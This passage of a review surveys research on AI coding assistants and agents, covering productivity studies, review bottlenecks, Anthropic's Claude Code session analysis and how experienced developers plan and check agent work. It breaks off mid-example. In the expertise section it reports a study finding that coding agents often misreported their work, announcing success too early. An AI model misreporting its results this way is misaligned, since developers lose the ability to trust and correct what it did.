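### Microsoft's heaviest Copilot weeks

By 2025 Microsoft could not repeat the 2022 experiment, because nearly everyone had Copilot. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) instead compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it. The study followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025, and counted Copilot suggestions, prompts and acceptances in the code editor.

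Their model can be written as:

log(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + a × coding hours + b × browser hours + Copilot level

The engineer term accounts for everything about a person that stays the same, including skill, and the week term for holidays and other events that affect everyone. The coefficient for the highest level of Copilot use is 0.340, which means 40.5% more pull requests (e^0.340 − 1) than in weeks without Copilot, at the same number of coding and browser hours. The increase was 21% in weeks with 1 to 41 interactions and 39% in weeks with 42 to 164, so using Copilot more than that added little.

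Engineers may use Copilot more in weeks when they would have been more productive anyway. Heilman and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways. Using Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel or Teams had almost no relation to pull requests, which suggests that general enthusiasm for AI wasn't responsible. Engineers' heavy Copilot weeks also coincided with only 1% to 2% more pull requests from their teammates, so shared deadlines can't explain much. But the design still assumes that no unmeasured difference between weeks raises both Copilot use and output, and nobody can check this directly. A run of small, clearly described tasks could raise both, although the researchers' tests for smaller pull requests and easier types of task did not overturn the result. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

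Weighting the estimate for each level of Copilot use by its share of weeks gives an average effect of about 23%. This is lower than the 40.5% partly because engineers didn't use Copilot at all in about a third of the weeks.

### More code, but little more finished software

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, also found 23% more pull requests, though for agents only and with a different method. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, task lists and calendars, so the economists could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

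Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times. Suppose firm A starts using agents in March, firm B starts in September, and firm C never does. From March to August, B and C show how A might have developed without agents. From September, C does the same for B. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing is close to arbitrary, because security reviews, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others. The estimates would be too high if the firms that finished these steps quickly were also about to become more productive for other reasons.

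| Outcome | Autocomplete and chat assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

All three increases in code are statistically significant for agents, but for assistants only the increase in commits is significant. The percentages are averages over whole firms, including people who never used the tools, so the effect on a regular user should be larger.

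To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as resolved in the tracking system Jira, which happens once the code is in use. Their estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%, but a rise of 8% or 10% would still fit the data. A simple count would miss a gain if firms completed the same number of tasks but the tasks were larger. Chen and Stratton checked for this with a machine learning model that predicted how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no evidence of it.

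The likely cause is code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Jellyfish wrote in its summary of an earlier version of the research that "code quality doesn't seem to be suffering," which is hard to reconcile with the extra revisions. Reviewers may have become stricter with code they knew an agent had written. In the earlier Microsoft experiment with autocomplete, however, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, so the problem seems to be new with agents.

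This also complicates the comparison of juniors and seniors. A count of pull requests credits the person who submitted the code and leaves out the hours that a reviewer, often a more senior developer, spent checking it. When a junior with an agent submits twice as many changes, some of the junior's measured gain depends on extra review work by a senior colleague, whose own output may fall as a result.

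### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose that a feature takes 30 hours of work. Writing the code takes 10 of them, review takes 5, and the remaining 15 go on meetings, requirements and everything else. If an agent makes the coding three times as fast, it takes 3⅓ hours, and the whole feature takes 23⅓. The team is then 30 / 23⅓ ≈ 1.29 times as fast. More generally, if coding is a share s of the work and becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

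1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding is one third of the job, even instant coding would make the job only 1.5 times as fast, assuming the other work doesn't grow. If review takes 7.5 hours instead of 5, the total rises to about 25.8 hours and the speed-up shrinks to 1.16. If review grows to 11⅔ hours, the gain disappears.

Review can hold a team back even if each review takes no longer than before. For example, a team might write 18 pull requests a week and have enough reviewers for 20. If agents help it write 23% more, or about 22, it can merge only 20, 11% more than before. The review queue then grows by about two pull requests every week.

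Demirer, Musolff and Yang built a more general model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to public releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. A σ below 1 means that the two are complements, as code and review are. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is set to 0.5 for illustration, tripling the code multiplies output by 1.24 at the next stage and by only 1.10 at the stage after that. Even unlimited code would multiply the next stage's output by only 1.26.

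The gains also shrink in their GitHub data. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both local and cloud-based agents produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but only 1.5 times as many projects and 1.3 times as many releases. The estimates come from matching each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were not randomly assigned, and developers may well adopt an agent just before starting a big project, which would exaggerate the effect. This probably affects the size of the gains more than how they shrink from one stage to the next. In the app stores, too, the number of new apps began rising in mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

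If code is becoming easier to produce but not easier to check, the skills used in review become more valuable, even where juniors show the largest increase in code. Review may not remain a bottleneck, though, because some developers already hand part of it to other agents, and a model whose code needed fewer corrections would also reduce the amount of review needed.

### Laboratory results and company results

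Laboratory experiments usually end when the code works. They leave out code review by colleagues and the delays of a real release, so one would expect them to find larger gains than companies do.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, found this pattern when they combined 16 productivity results from 14 studies. The studies measured different things, such as minutes per task or commits per month, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

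g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small studies. For completion times, the sign is flipped so that a positive g always means higher productivity. A g of 0.33 is a gain of about a third of a standard deviation, not a 33% gain. That is a saving of about 10 minutes if task times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and about 30 minutes if the standard deviation is 90 minutes.

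The pooled estimate is g = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). The average was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the company and open-source estimates don't differ significantly from zero. The setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies. Weaker study designs could also explain part of the difference. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average g of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, but this gap wasn't statistically significant.

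The pooled estimate hardly changed as newer studies came in, and Maier and colleagues suggest that better models may not be the main driver of productivity. Their data are too limited to conclude much about this, because the studies end in 2025 and the most common tool was Copilot. The analysis therefore contains little evidence on agents and none on the models of 2026.

Pooling the studies did not settle who gains more either. The results for students, experienced developers and mixed groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.138), but the analysis split 16 results among these three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

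## Expertise and success in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

The company studies measured experience by tenure, job level or past activity, which are poor guides to how well a person knows a given task. Anthropic tried to rate that knowledge directly in an analysis published in June 2026, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions went better when the user seemed to know the task well, but whether the user worked in software made much less difference.

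### How a model rated the sessions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each one. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers saw only aggregated results.

The model rated how expert the user seemed at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. For the online shop's delivery bug, "delivery is broken, please fix it" would suggest a novice, while a request that gives the €50 threshold, explains how vouchers count and asks for a test of a €54 basket would suggest an expert.

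The model also judged whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. It scored the evidence for success, such as a commit that matched the work, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic calls a session a verified success if the model judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence of this kind. The analysis of success leaves out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

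Verified success is a strict measure, so a rate of 15% doesn't mean that the other 85% of sessions failed. Someone who gets a working script, copies it and closes the window has succeeded but may leave no hard signal.

### Success by expertise

| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
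| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only slightly better than intermediate users. The gap is also large on the looser measure, with 23% of novice sessions failing outright, compared with 8% or 9% of sessions at intermediate level and above.

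A session counts as troubled if it contains strong evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A troubled session counts as "abandoned" if it failed and produced no code. A failed attempt to write a document could therefore count as abandoned even if the user didn't give up.

Anthropic points out that experts run into trouble less often than novices and on more valuable tasks. It estimates that experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much on average, and suggests that this difference may explain part of the gap in recovery rates. But harder problems should lower experts' recovery rate, so the comparison could equally understate their advantage.

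### Why occupation matters less

The model also inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of software workers, and managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success.

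These small gaps between occupations are compatible with the large gaps between levels of expertise because the two comparisons sort people differently. The accountant in Anthropic's example is new to Python but knows the rules for the script, and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The accountant therefore counts as an expert at this task despite working outside software. The senior engineer who is new to Rust works in software but is not an expert at the task.

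Some invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Suppose that novices reach verified success in 15% of sessions and everyone else in 31%, whatever their job. Suppose also that novice sessions make up 10% of software workers' sessions and 30% of other people's:

- Software workers: 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 31% = 29.4%
- Other occupations: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 31% = 26.2%

The gap is about three points, close to the actual gap of four points (30% versus 26%) across all sessions, with or without code. In this example, expertise doubles the success rate, a software job has no effect of its own, and people outside software are three times as likely to be novices at their task.

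Anthropic concludes that success depends more on command of a domain than on the ability to write code. The data support only the narrower claim that people can succeed without a software job, because the expertise rating doesn't separate knowledge of a field such as accounting from knowledge of software fundamentals. When the task is to restructure a database, knowing the task well largely means knowing about databases, and Anthropic's example of an expert session shows deep knowledge of a codebase. Mollick and Willison would both expect these results, so the study doesn't settle their disagreement.

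The occupational comparison also has a selection effect. Lawyers and accountants who use a coding agent are probably more technical than most of their colleagues, and they choose what to build. A lawyer's script that looks for missing clauses in a folder of contracts may be much easier than an engineer's typical task. Anthropic adjusted the expertise figures for differences in the work but reports the occupational ones as unadjusted shares. A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. In one, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well.

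Part of the five-point gap may also arise because software workers routinely commit code and run tests, which leaves hard signals of success. This would explain why the gap almost disappears under the looser measure, which doesn't require such signals. Anthropic similarly cautions that managers may simply be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted.

### Does expertise cause the success?

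The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings can influence each other. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. In a session that goes badly, the user may sound confused and receive many corrections, which lowers the expertise rating. Some of the apparent effect of expertise on success could therefore be an effect of the session's outcome on the expertise rating.

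Anthropic compares sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad occupational category. These controls do not address the problem, because the ratings of expertise and success still come from the same text. A better test would rate expertise from a user's earlier sessions and measure success from what later happened to the code.

Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for type of work but not those for expertise, which the logs don't record. The labels also agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions, but the two models could share a bias.

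*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar labels against human judgment. Its public dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have them logged. Two people rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Anthropic used, scored 0.60 against the final human ratings, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

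Sonnet 4.6 was much worse at describing the user. The labels included "expert nitpicker", for someone who makes precise corrections towards a stable goal, and "vague requester", for someone who leaves most decisions to the agent. It chose the same label as the human raters in only 46% of sessions, whereas the two humans agreed with each other in 79%. Anthropic's expertise scale used different questions, so its error rate may be lower, but the task is similar enough to cast doubt on the ratings of individual users.

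Random errors in the expertise ratings would mix experts with novices and make the gap in success look smaller than it is. More worryingly, the model may rate users as less expert because their sessions went badly, which would make the gap look larger. This risk is greatest in short sessions, where the model has little to judge from. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when Claude has to label every conversation, it will do so even without enough evidence. The occupation classifier could leave a session unclassified, but Anthropic describes no such option for expertise.

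The measure of success could also miss novices' failures. If the shop's owner doesn't notice that the new code overcharges some customers and writes "perfect, thanks", the session can count as a verified success. The agent's own report may be wrong too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 public sessions, including 5,785 from an early version of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its work, often by announcing success too early. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent made the correction only after the developer pushed back. The study covers only problems that developers noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

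### Other explanations

Users choose their own tasks, and experts may choose ones that suit an agent. Anthropic's controls address this objection better than the others, but only partly. The estimated value of a task comes from a rough comparison with freelance job postings, and two tasks of equal value can differ greatly in difficulty or clarity. OpenAI's data on its own coding agent, Codex, suggest that task choice varies with seniority. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that early-career staff at client companies used Codex heavily for writing code, while managers and executives used it more for documents. Work such as deployment and configuration, however, was common at most levels.

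Practice with AI tools is another possible cause. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) analysed a million conversations from February 2026, drawn from the Claude chat product and other companies' software that runs on Claude. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, longer-standing users had a higher success rate even after controls for the type of task, the model and the country. People with more practice may give clearer instructions, which the session study would count as expertise at the task, and its listed controls don't include how long someone has used Claude. Longer-standing users may also do better because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

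The controls don't show whether anyone used the code afterwards. SWE-chat provides some evidence because it links sessions to commits. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit, compared with 44% in the first release of the data in April 2026, which covered fewer projects. The true figure is probably lower, since a session may not enter the dataset if the user discards all its output.

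Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. When the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% when human and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate may reflect less scrutiny. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the mostly agent-written commits and 0.15 in the jointly written ones. These figures don't separate users by expertise, so they can't confirm that experts' sessions produce more useful code.

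Anthropic also left out runs in which a program starts Claude Code or a user gives it a single prompt and no further direction. It says these runs make up a substantial share of activity. The findings therefore apply only to sessions in which a person and the agent exchange messages. If experts automate the jobs they understand best, the results for experts leave out those successes.

Anthropic is studying its own product and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people in any occupation can use it. Outside researchers have since gained some access to its data. METR submitted its own questions about roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic could object to the write-up only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy. However, Claude labelled the conversations on Anthropic's servers, and METR never saw the transcripts. METR's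 study is also not a replication of the finding on expertise.

### Who makes the decisions

The study suggests that knowledge of the task may matter because users make most of the planning decisions. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Knowing what the result should be helps with planning, while coding fluency helps mainly with execution.

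The boundary between the two is not always clear. In the shop example, the agent's last edit made a customer with a €54 basket and a voucher pay for delivery. This was a decision about a business rule, but the agent made it in a line of code, where the model might count it as execution or miss it. Agents seldom ask about such decisions. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked the user a question in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half.

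Claude took about 12 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, per prompt from an expert and 5 per prompt from a novice. It wrote about 3,200 words per prompt for experts and 600 for novices. Much of this difference reflects the kind of session. After controls for type of work, task value, month, occupation and model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41) and 63% more text (1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63), compared with 140% and more than 400% before the controls.

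A user can get a long run by giving detailed instructions or by leaving nearly everything to the agent, so long runs are not necessarily a sign of skilled direction. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, more than in a typical expert session.

### Fewer sessions spent fixing code

The share of sessions mainly spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Over the same period, the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

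The share of sessions spent fixing bugs can fall even if people fix as many bugs as before. If there were 33 fixing sessions in both October and April, and other sessions grew from 67 to about 141, the share would drop from 33% to 19%. Use of coding agents was growing fast enough to make this plausible.

The growth of writing and data analysis explains little of the fall in fixing's share of sessions. If we exclude both, fixing fell from 33 out of 90 sessions (37%) to 19 out of 80 (24%). If we also exclude operating software, which leaves the work of writing and maintaining code, it fell from 43% to 32%.

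Better models are an obvious possible explanation. The period began a month before the releases that Willison regards as a turning point, and success rates rose both inside and outside software occupations. Tang and colleagues provide some support from public sessions, where developers objected less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, and faulty code accounted for a smaller share of their objections. But for agents that run in a terminal, as Claude Code usually does, the decline in that share could be due to chance. Violations of developers' explicit instructions and inaccurate reports by the agent made up a growing share of the problems.

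Some bug fixing may also now happen in sessions labeled as building. Each session has only one label, so if an agent writes a feature, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes, the whole session counts as building. This becomes more likely as people delegate larger jobs. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues estimated that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Some bug fixing may also have shifted to the unattended runs that Anthropic excluded.

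In the first two cases, people would have less routine debugging to do, but the figures don't show whether they need less debugging skill, because the study doesn't record who worked out the cause of a bug or whether a person or an agent wrote the original code. The estimated value of the remaining fixing sessions rose by about 32%, as one would expect if agents had dealt with the easier bugs and left people the harder ones. But the value of building sessions rose more, by 43%, so people may have been giving agents more ambitious work of every kind.

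## How experienced developers direct and check agents

Anthropic's session data show that users make most of the planning decisions, but the data don't show how experienced developers prepare requests or check the results. Researchers have studied this by watching people work.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025 and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. Those observed had a median of nine years, brought their own tasks, and used tools such as Cursor and Claude Code with models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The survey went to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% replied, so it mostly reflects the views of enthusiasts.

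### Long plans, short steps

Eleven of the 13 developers were doing more than debugging, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written. They then gave the agent a few steps at a time, and the median developer gave it 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of 70 or more steps but never had the agent do more than six at once. One of these developers averaged 2.2 steps per prompt. At that rate, a 70-step plan takes about 32 prompts, and the developer can check the work after each one.

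How the developers checked the agent's work depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine worked within their expertise and reviewed every change. Three had unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but they tested the running program, and one used a debugger when the agent's code didn't work properly. Two of these three refused packages that the agent tried to install. The remaining developer restructured an unfamiliar codebase himself and used the agent to explain it. When these developers lacked domain expertise, they relied on basic software engineering practices.

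In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their existing expertise was critical to using agents well, but this is their opinion, and experienced developers have an interest in believing it.

Developers may have delegated more since then. *The Work Behind Delegation* combines observations of 19 experienced developers with 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Developers still planned first, and some had the agent interview them about missing details or asked a second model to criticise the plan. But some posted that they then let agents run "for days without interruption", though nobody has checked these claims.

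### Which tasks they hand over

Huang and colleagues also counted how many survey respondents mentioned a type of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
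| Code that needs no correction | 5 | 23 |
| Existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |

These are counts of opinions about the agents of 2025, and most respondents didn't mention most of the tasks. A task's category also depends on who delegates it. Someone who understands a complex task can divide it into simple ones, which moves the work from the bottom of the table towards the top.

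One observed developer had used agents to move a project to the React library, a job that sounds complex. It took three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. Huang and colleagues suspect it went well because React is common and the existing code showed the agent what to build. So the job may have been large but similar to what the agent had seen in training.

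### The same request, written twice

Suppose that the online shop wants to sell gift wrapping. A vague request would be: "Let customers add gift wrapping at checkout for €4." An experienced developer might add the following:

| Addition | Possible result without it | Skill that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge €4 per order, not per item | Five wrapped books cost €20 extra | Domain expertise |
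| The fee does not count towards free delivery from €50 | A €48 basket ships free once wrapped | Domain expertise |
| Remove the fee if the customer deletes the last item that can be wrapped | The shop charges for wrapping an emailed gift card | Testing |
| Save the fee as a separate line of the order | Staff can't refund the wrapping alone | System design |
| Leave the voucher code alone and add no new packages | The developer has unrelated changes to review | Code review |
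| Add a test: a €48 basket with wrapping costs €56.95 | A wrong total looks plausible | Testing and domain expertise |
| Propose a plan, then do only the first step | A mistake spreads before anyone sees it | Breaking down work |

The test works because the two readings of the request give different totals. If the fee doesn't count towards free delivery, the total is 48 + 4 + 4.95 = €56.95. If it does, the total is €52. A €60 basket would come to €64 either way, so that test would pass even with the wrong rule. A good tester knows to ask about a basket just below the threshold, and the shop's owner knows which total is right. None of the additions requires fluency in a programming language.

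The example is invented, but the developers in these studies wrote similar requests. Huang and colleagues observed one who wanted to let users score annotations from 1 to 4. The developer specified the keys to press and where the score should appear, excluded one panel, listed three steps, and told the agent to do only the first. A Reddit user quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* writes a "change contract", which lists the files the agent may edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must leave alone.

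Even a detailed request leaves things out. A developer in the same study said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the missing parts show up only during review.

### Does the extra care help?

Huang and colleagues did not measure whether careful control produced better software. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in an earlier study, *Sharp Tools*. They watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. Only three had used Cursor before. The 19 developers worked on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to, and dropped four for unrelated reasons. They solved 16 of the other 29, where "solved" means the developer was satisfied with the change.

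| What the developer did | Solved if they did | Solved if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent one part of the issue at a time, not the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied knowledge of the project | 64% (14 of 22) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Wrote some code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | 60% (6 of 10) |

People debug when something has gone wrong, so the last row doesn't show that debugging is useless. The other rows have a similar problem, because a developer who already understands an issue can divide it up, explain it and write part of the solution, and might have solved it with any method. The samples are also tiny. If project knowledge made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the second row, in the same direction, about 12% of the time.

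Developers with more than ten recent commits to a project supplied their own knowledge in 70% of the prompts that asked for code, compared with 48% for other developers. If that knowledge helps the agent, familiarity with a codebase carries over to working with agents.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested plans more rigorously by controlling what the agent received. They analysed 21,120 runs of the research agent SWE-agent on bugs and other issues from real projects (Felder and colleagues give the number of runs as 16,991). The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and check the repair. In other runs, they removed the plan, deleted or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

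They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occurred, order is the share that occurred in the right sequence, and fidelity falls below 1 if the agent does things outside the plan. Compliance is the geometric mean of the three. An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops completes two of the four planned phases and skips both test phases. Its coverage and order are each 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

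All four models solved fewer issues without a plan, and repeating the standard plan helped all four. But a plan with a phase missing could be worse than no plan, because it could keep an agent from doing something useful that it would have done by default. Even without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote a test to reproduce the bug, apparently because they had learned to do so in training. When the plan listed the other three phases but left out this one, they wrote the test less consistently and solved notably fewer issues.

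A good plan can also fail if one of its steps goes wrong. Each model solved some issues only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect test and then keep changing the code to pass it. A developer who put the wrong total in the gift-wrapping test could cause the same problem.

These results come from small or older models following general routines for fixing bugs, so they don't show how much a developer's own plan for a feature helps a current agent. The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, produced malformed commands in hundreds of runs, which explains much of its poor performance with altered plans.

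### What developers have to learn afresh

Experienced developers are used to deciding how far to trust a colleague's work, but an agent gives different signals. One participant in the Cursor study lost confidence in the agent because it would revert a change as soon as he called it wrong. Such agreement is weak evidence that the change was wrong. Another participant got more useful answers by asking open questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, and found further problems in the code that way.

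Developers' knowledge of an agent's limits also goes out of date. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents said newer models could handle tasks that he had needed to break into small pieces a few months earlier. A developer who learned to delegate in early 2025 may now supervise some work too closely, but a habit of trusting the agent can be just as misleading when the work changes.

Trust also matters when an agent asks for permission to run a command or use a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and surveyed 115 more. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. But people can also keep approving requests out of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised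 a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

About a third of Huang and colleagues' survey respondents had run several agents at once. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* sometimes watched YouTube while waiting instead of starting more agents. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), researchers spoke to 14 developers who regularly run agents in parallel and found that coordinating and monitoring the sessions was a burden. After an interruption, the developer has to work out again what each agent was doing. Experience of managing people may help with this, but these studies didn't compare managers with other developers.

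Developers already knew how to review code, but agents have changed how much they review and how well they know it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, mostly at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. One developer compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Each correction could also change other parts of the code, so developers had to review it all again. These difficulties may contribute to the slower reviews that Chen and Stratton found across firms.

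To save time, some of these developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or judged the code by the quality of the agent's plan. Judging by the plan is risky because developers may not have read it properly either. In interviews with ten practitioners, Felder and colleagues found that six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that after repeated confirmations, they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". If the agent departs from the plan, as it often did in Liu and colleagues' runs, a developer who only skimmed the plan hasn't properly checked it or the code.

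Felder and colleagues built a tool that breaks a plan into parts so developers can question its assumptions and add conditions for success. In a trial with 16 developers, participants felt more in control and made more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, but they also took longer.

### Habits worth keeping and habits worth dropping

In a comment reposted in Conffab's *Hoard things you know how to do* (2026), Willison writes that many of his tips for working with agents build on advice that had already served him without them. He thinks a large part of building software is knowing what is possible and roughly how to do it. He also recommends an account by the developer Lalit Maganti. Willison reports that Maganti spent eight years thinking about a set of tools for the database SQLite, then built them with AI in three months. The long preparation may have helped, but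 nobody can say how long the work would have taken without it.

Another developer, Paulund, describes a habit more specific to agents in *agentic engineering patterns* (2026). When something goes wrong, Paulund checks the harness before blaming the model. The cause might be a missing rule in the project's notes or a poor search of the codebase. This resembles ordinary debugging, but the developer has to know what the harness put into the context window.

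Some old habits get in the way. Experienced colleagues leave out what they both know, but an agent may need it spelled out. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found himself telling agents to use Python when that seemed obvious to him. Developers are also used to repairing code because rewriting it takes a lot of work. Those in the Cursor study returned to an earlier version in only 15% of issues, even though the tool made this easy. One participant thought afterwards that starting again with a better explanation could be quicker than asking the agent to fix its mistakes.

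Knowledge of particular tools may lose value too. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents said he had prompted by applying "the lessons of software engineering to narrative". But he never again wanted to care about the best way to do something in a particular version of a framework, and was glad to leave such details to the agent.

Laurie Voss goes further in a September 2026 post that Willison quotes. Voss assumes that reviewing, fixing and operating code will come to take little effort, as writing it already does. Finding out what people want, defining it precisely and making it pleasant to use would then become "the whole job". In the gift-wrapping request, a person would still need to supply the rules about price and delivery, but perhaps not the advice about how to store the fee.

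*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator without formal training in software engineering who built a healthcare platform with an agent as the main developer. The platform is in real use, and she could not have built it alone. She could not realistically check all the code by reading it, so she had to rely on other forms of control. The evidence comes from two interviews with her and the project's records. It shows that such a project is possible, but not how often one succeeds or whether an experienced engineer would have found faults that she missed.

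## Debugging and understanding when the agent writes the code

Unlike the operator of the healthcare platform, an engineer can look for faults by reading the code. The main argument that debugging remains valuable is that agents write code that looks right, so someone has to notice when it is wrong, find the cause and judge the repair. People often add that working with agents erodes debugging skill. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

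### Five steps

Suppose that the online shop receives a complaint. A customer opened the checkout with €45 of books, added another for €15 and saw "free delivery" on the screen, but the invoice includes €4.95 for delivery. An engineer might proceed like this:

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Open the checkout with a €45 basket, add a €15 book and pay. The charge appears again.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** Perhaps the invoice uses the total that the shop saved when the checkout opened. If so, a customer who opens the checkout with €60 and removes a €15 book should get free delivery on a €45 order. The engineer tries it, and this happens.
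3. **Isolate the cause.** Trace the total back through the code to the line that saves it only once.
4. **Fix it.** Save the total again whenever the basket changes.
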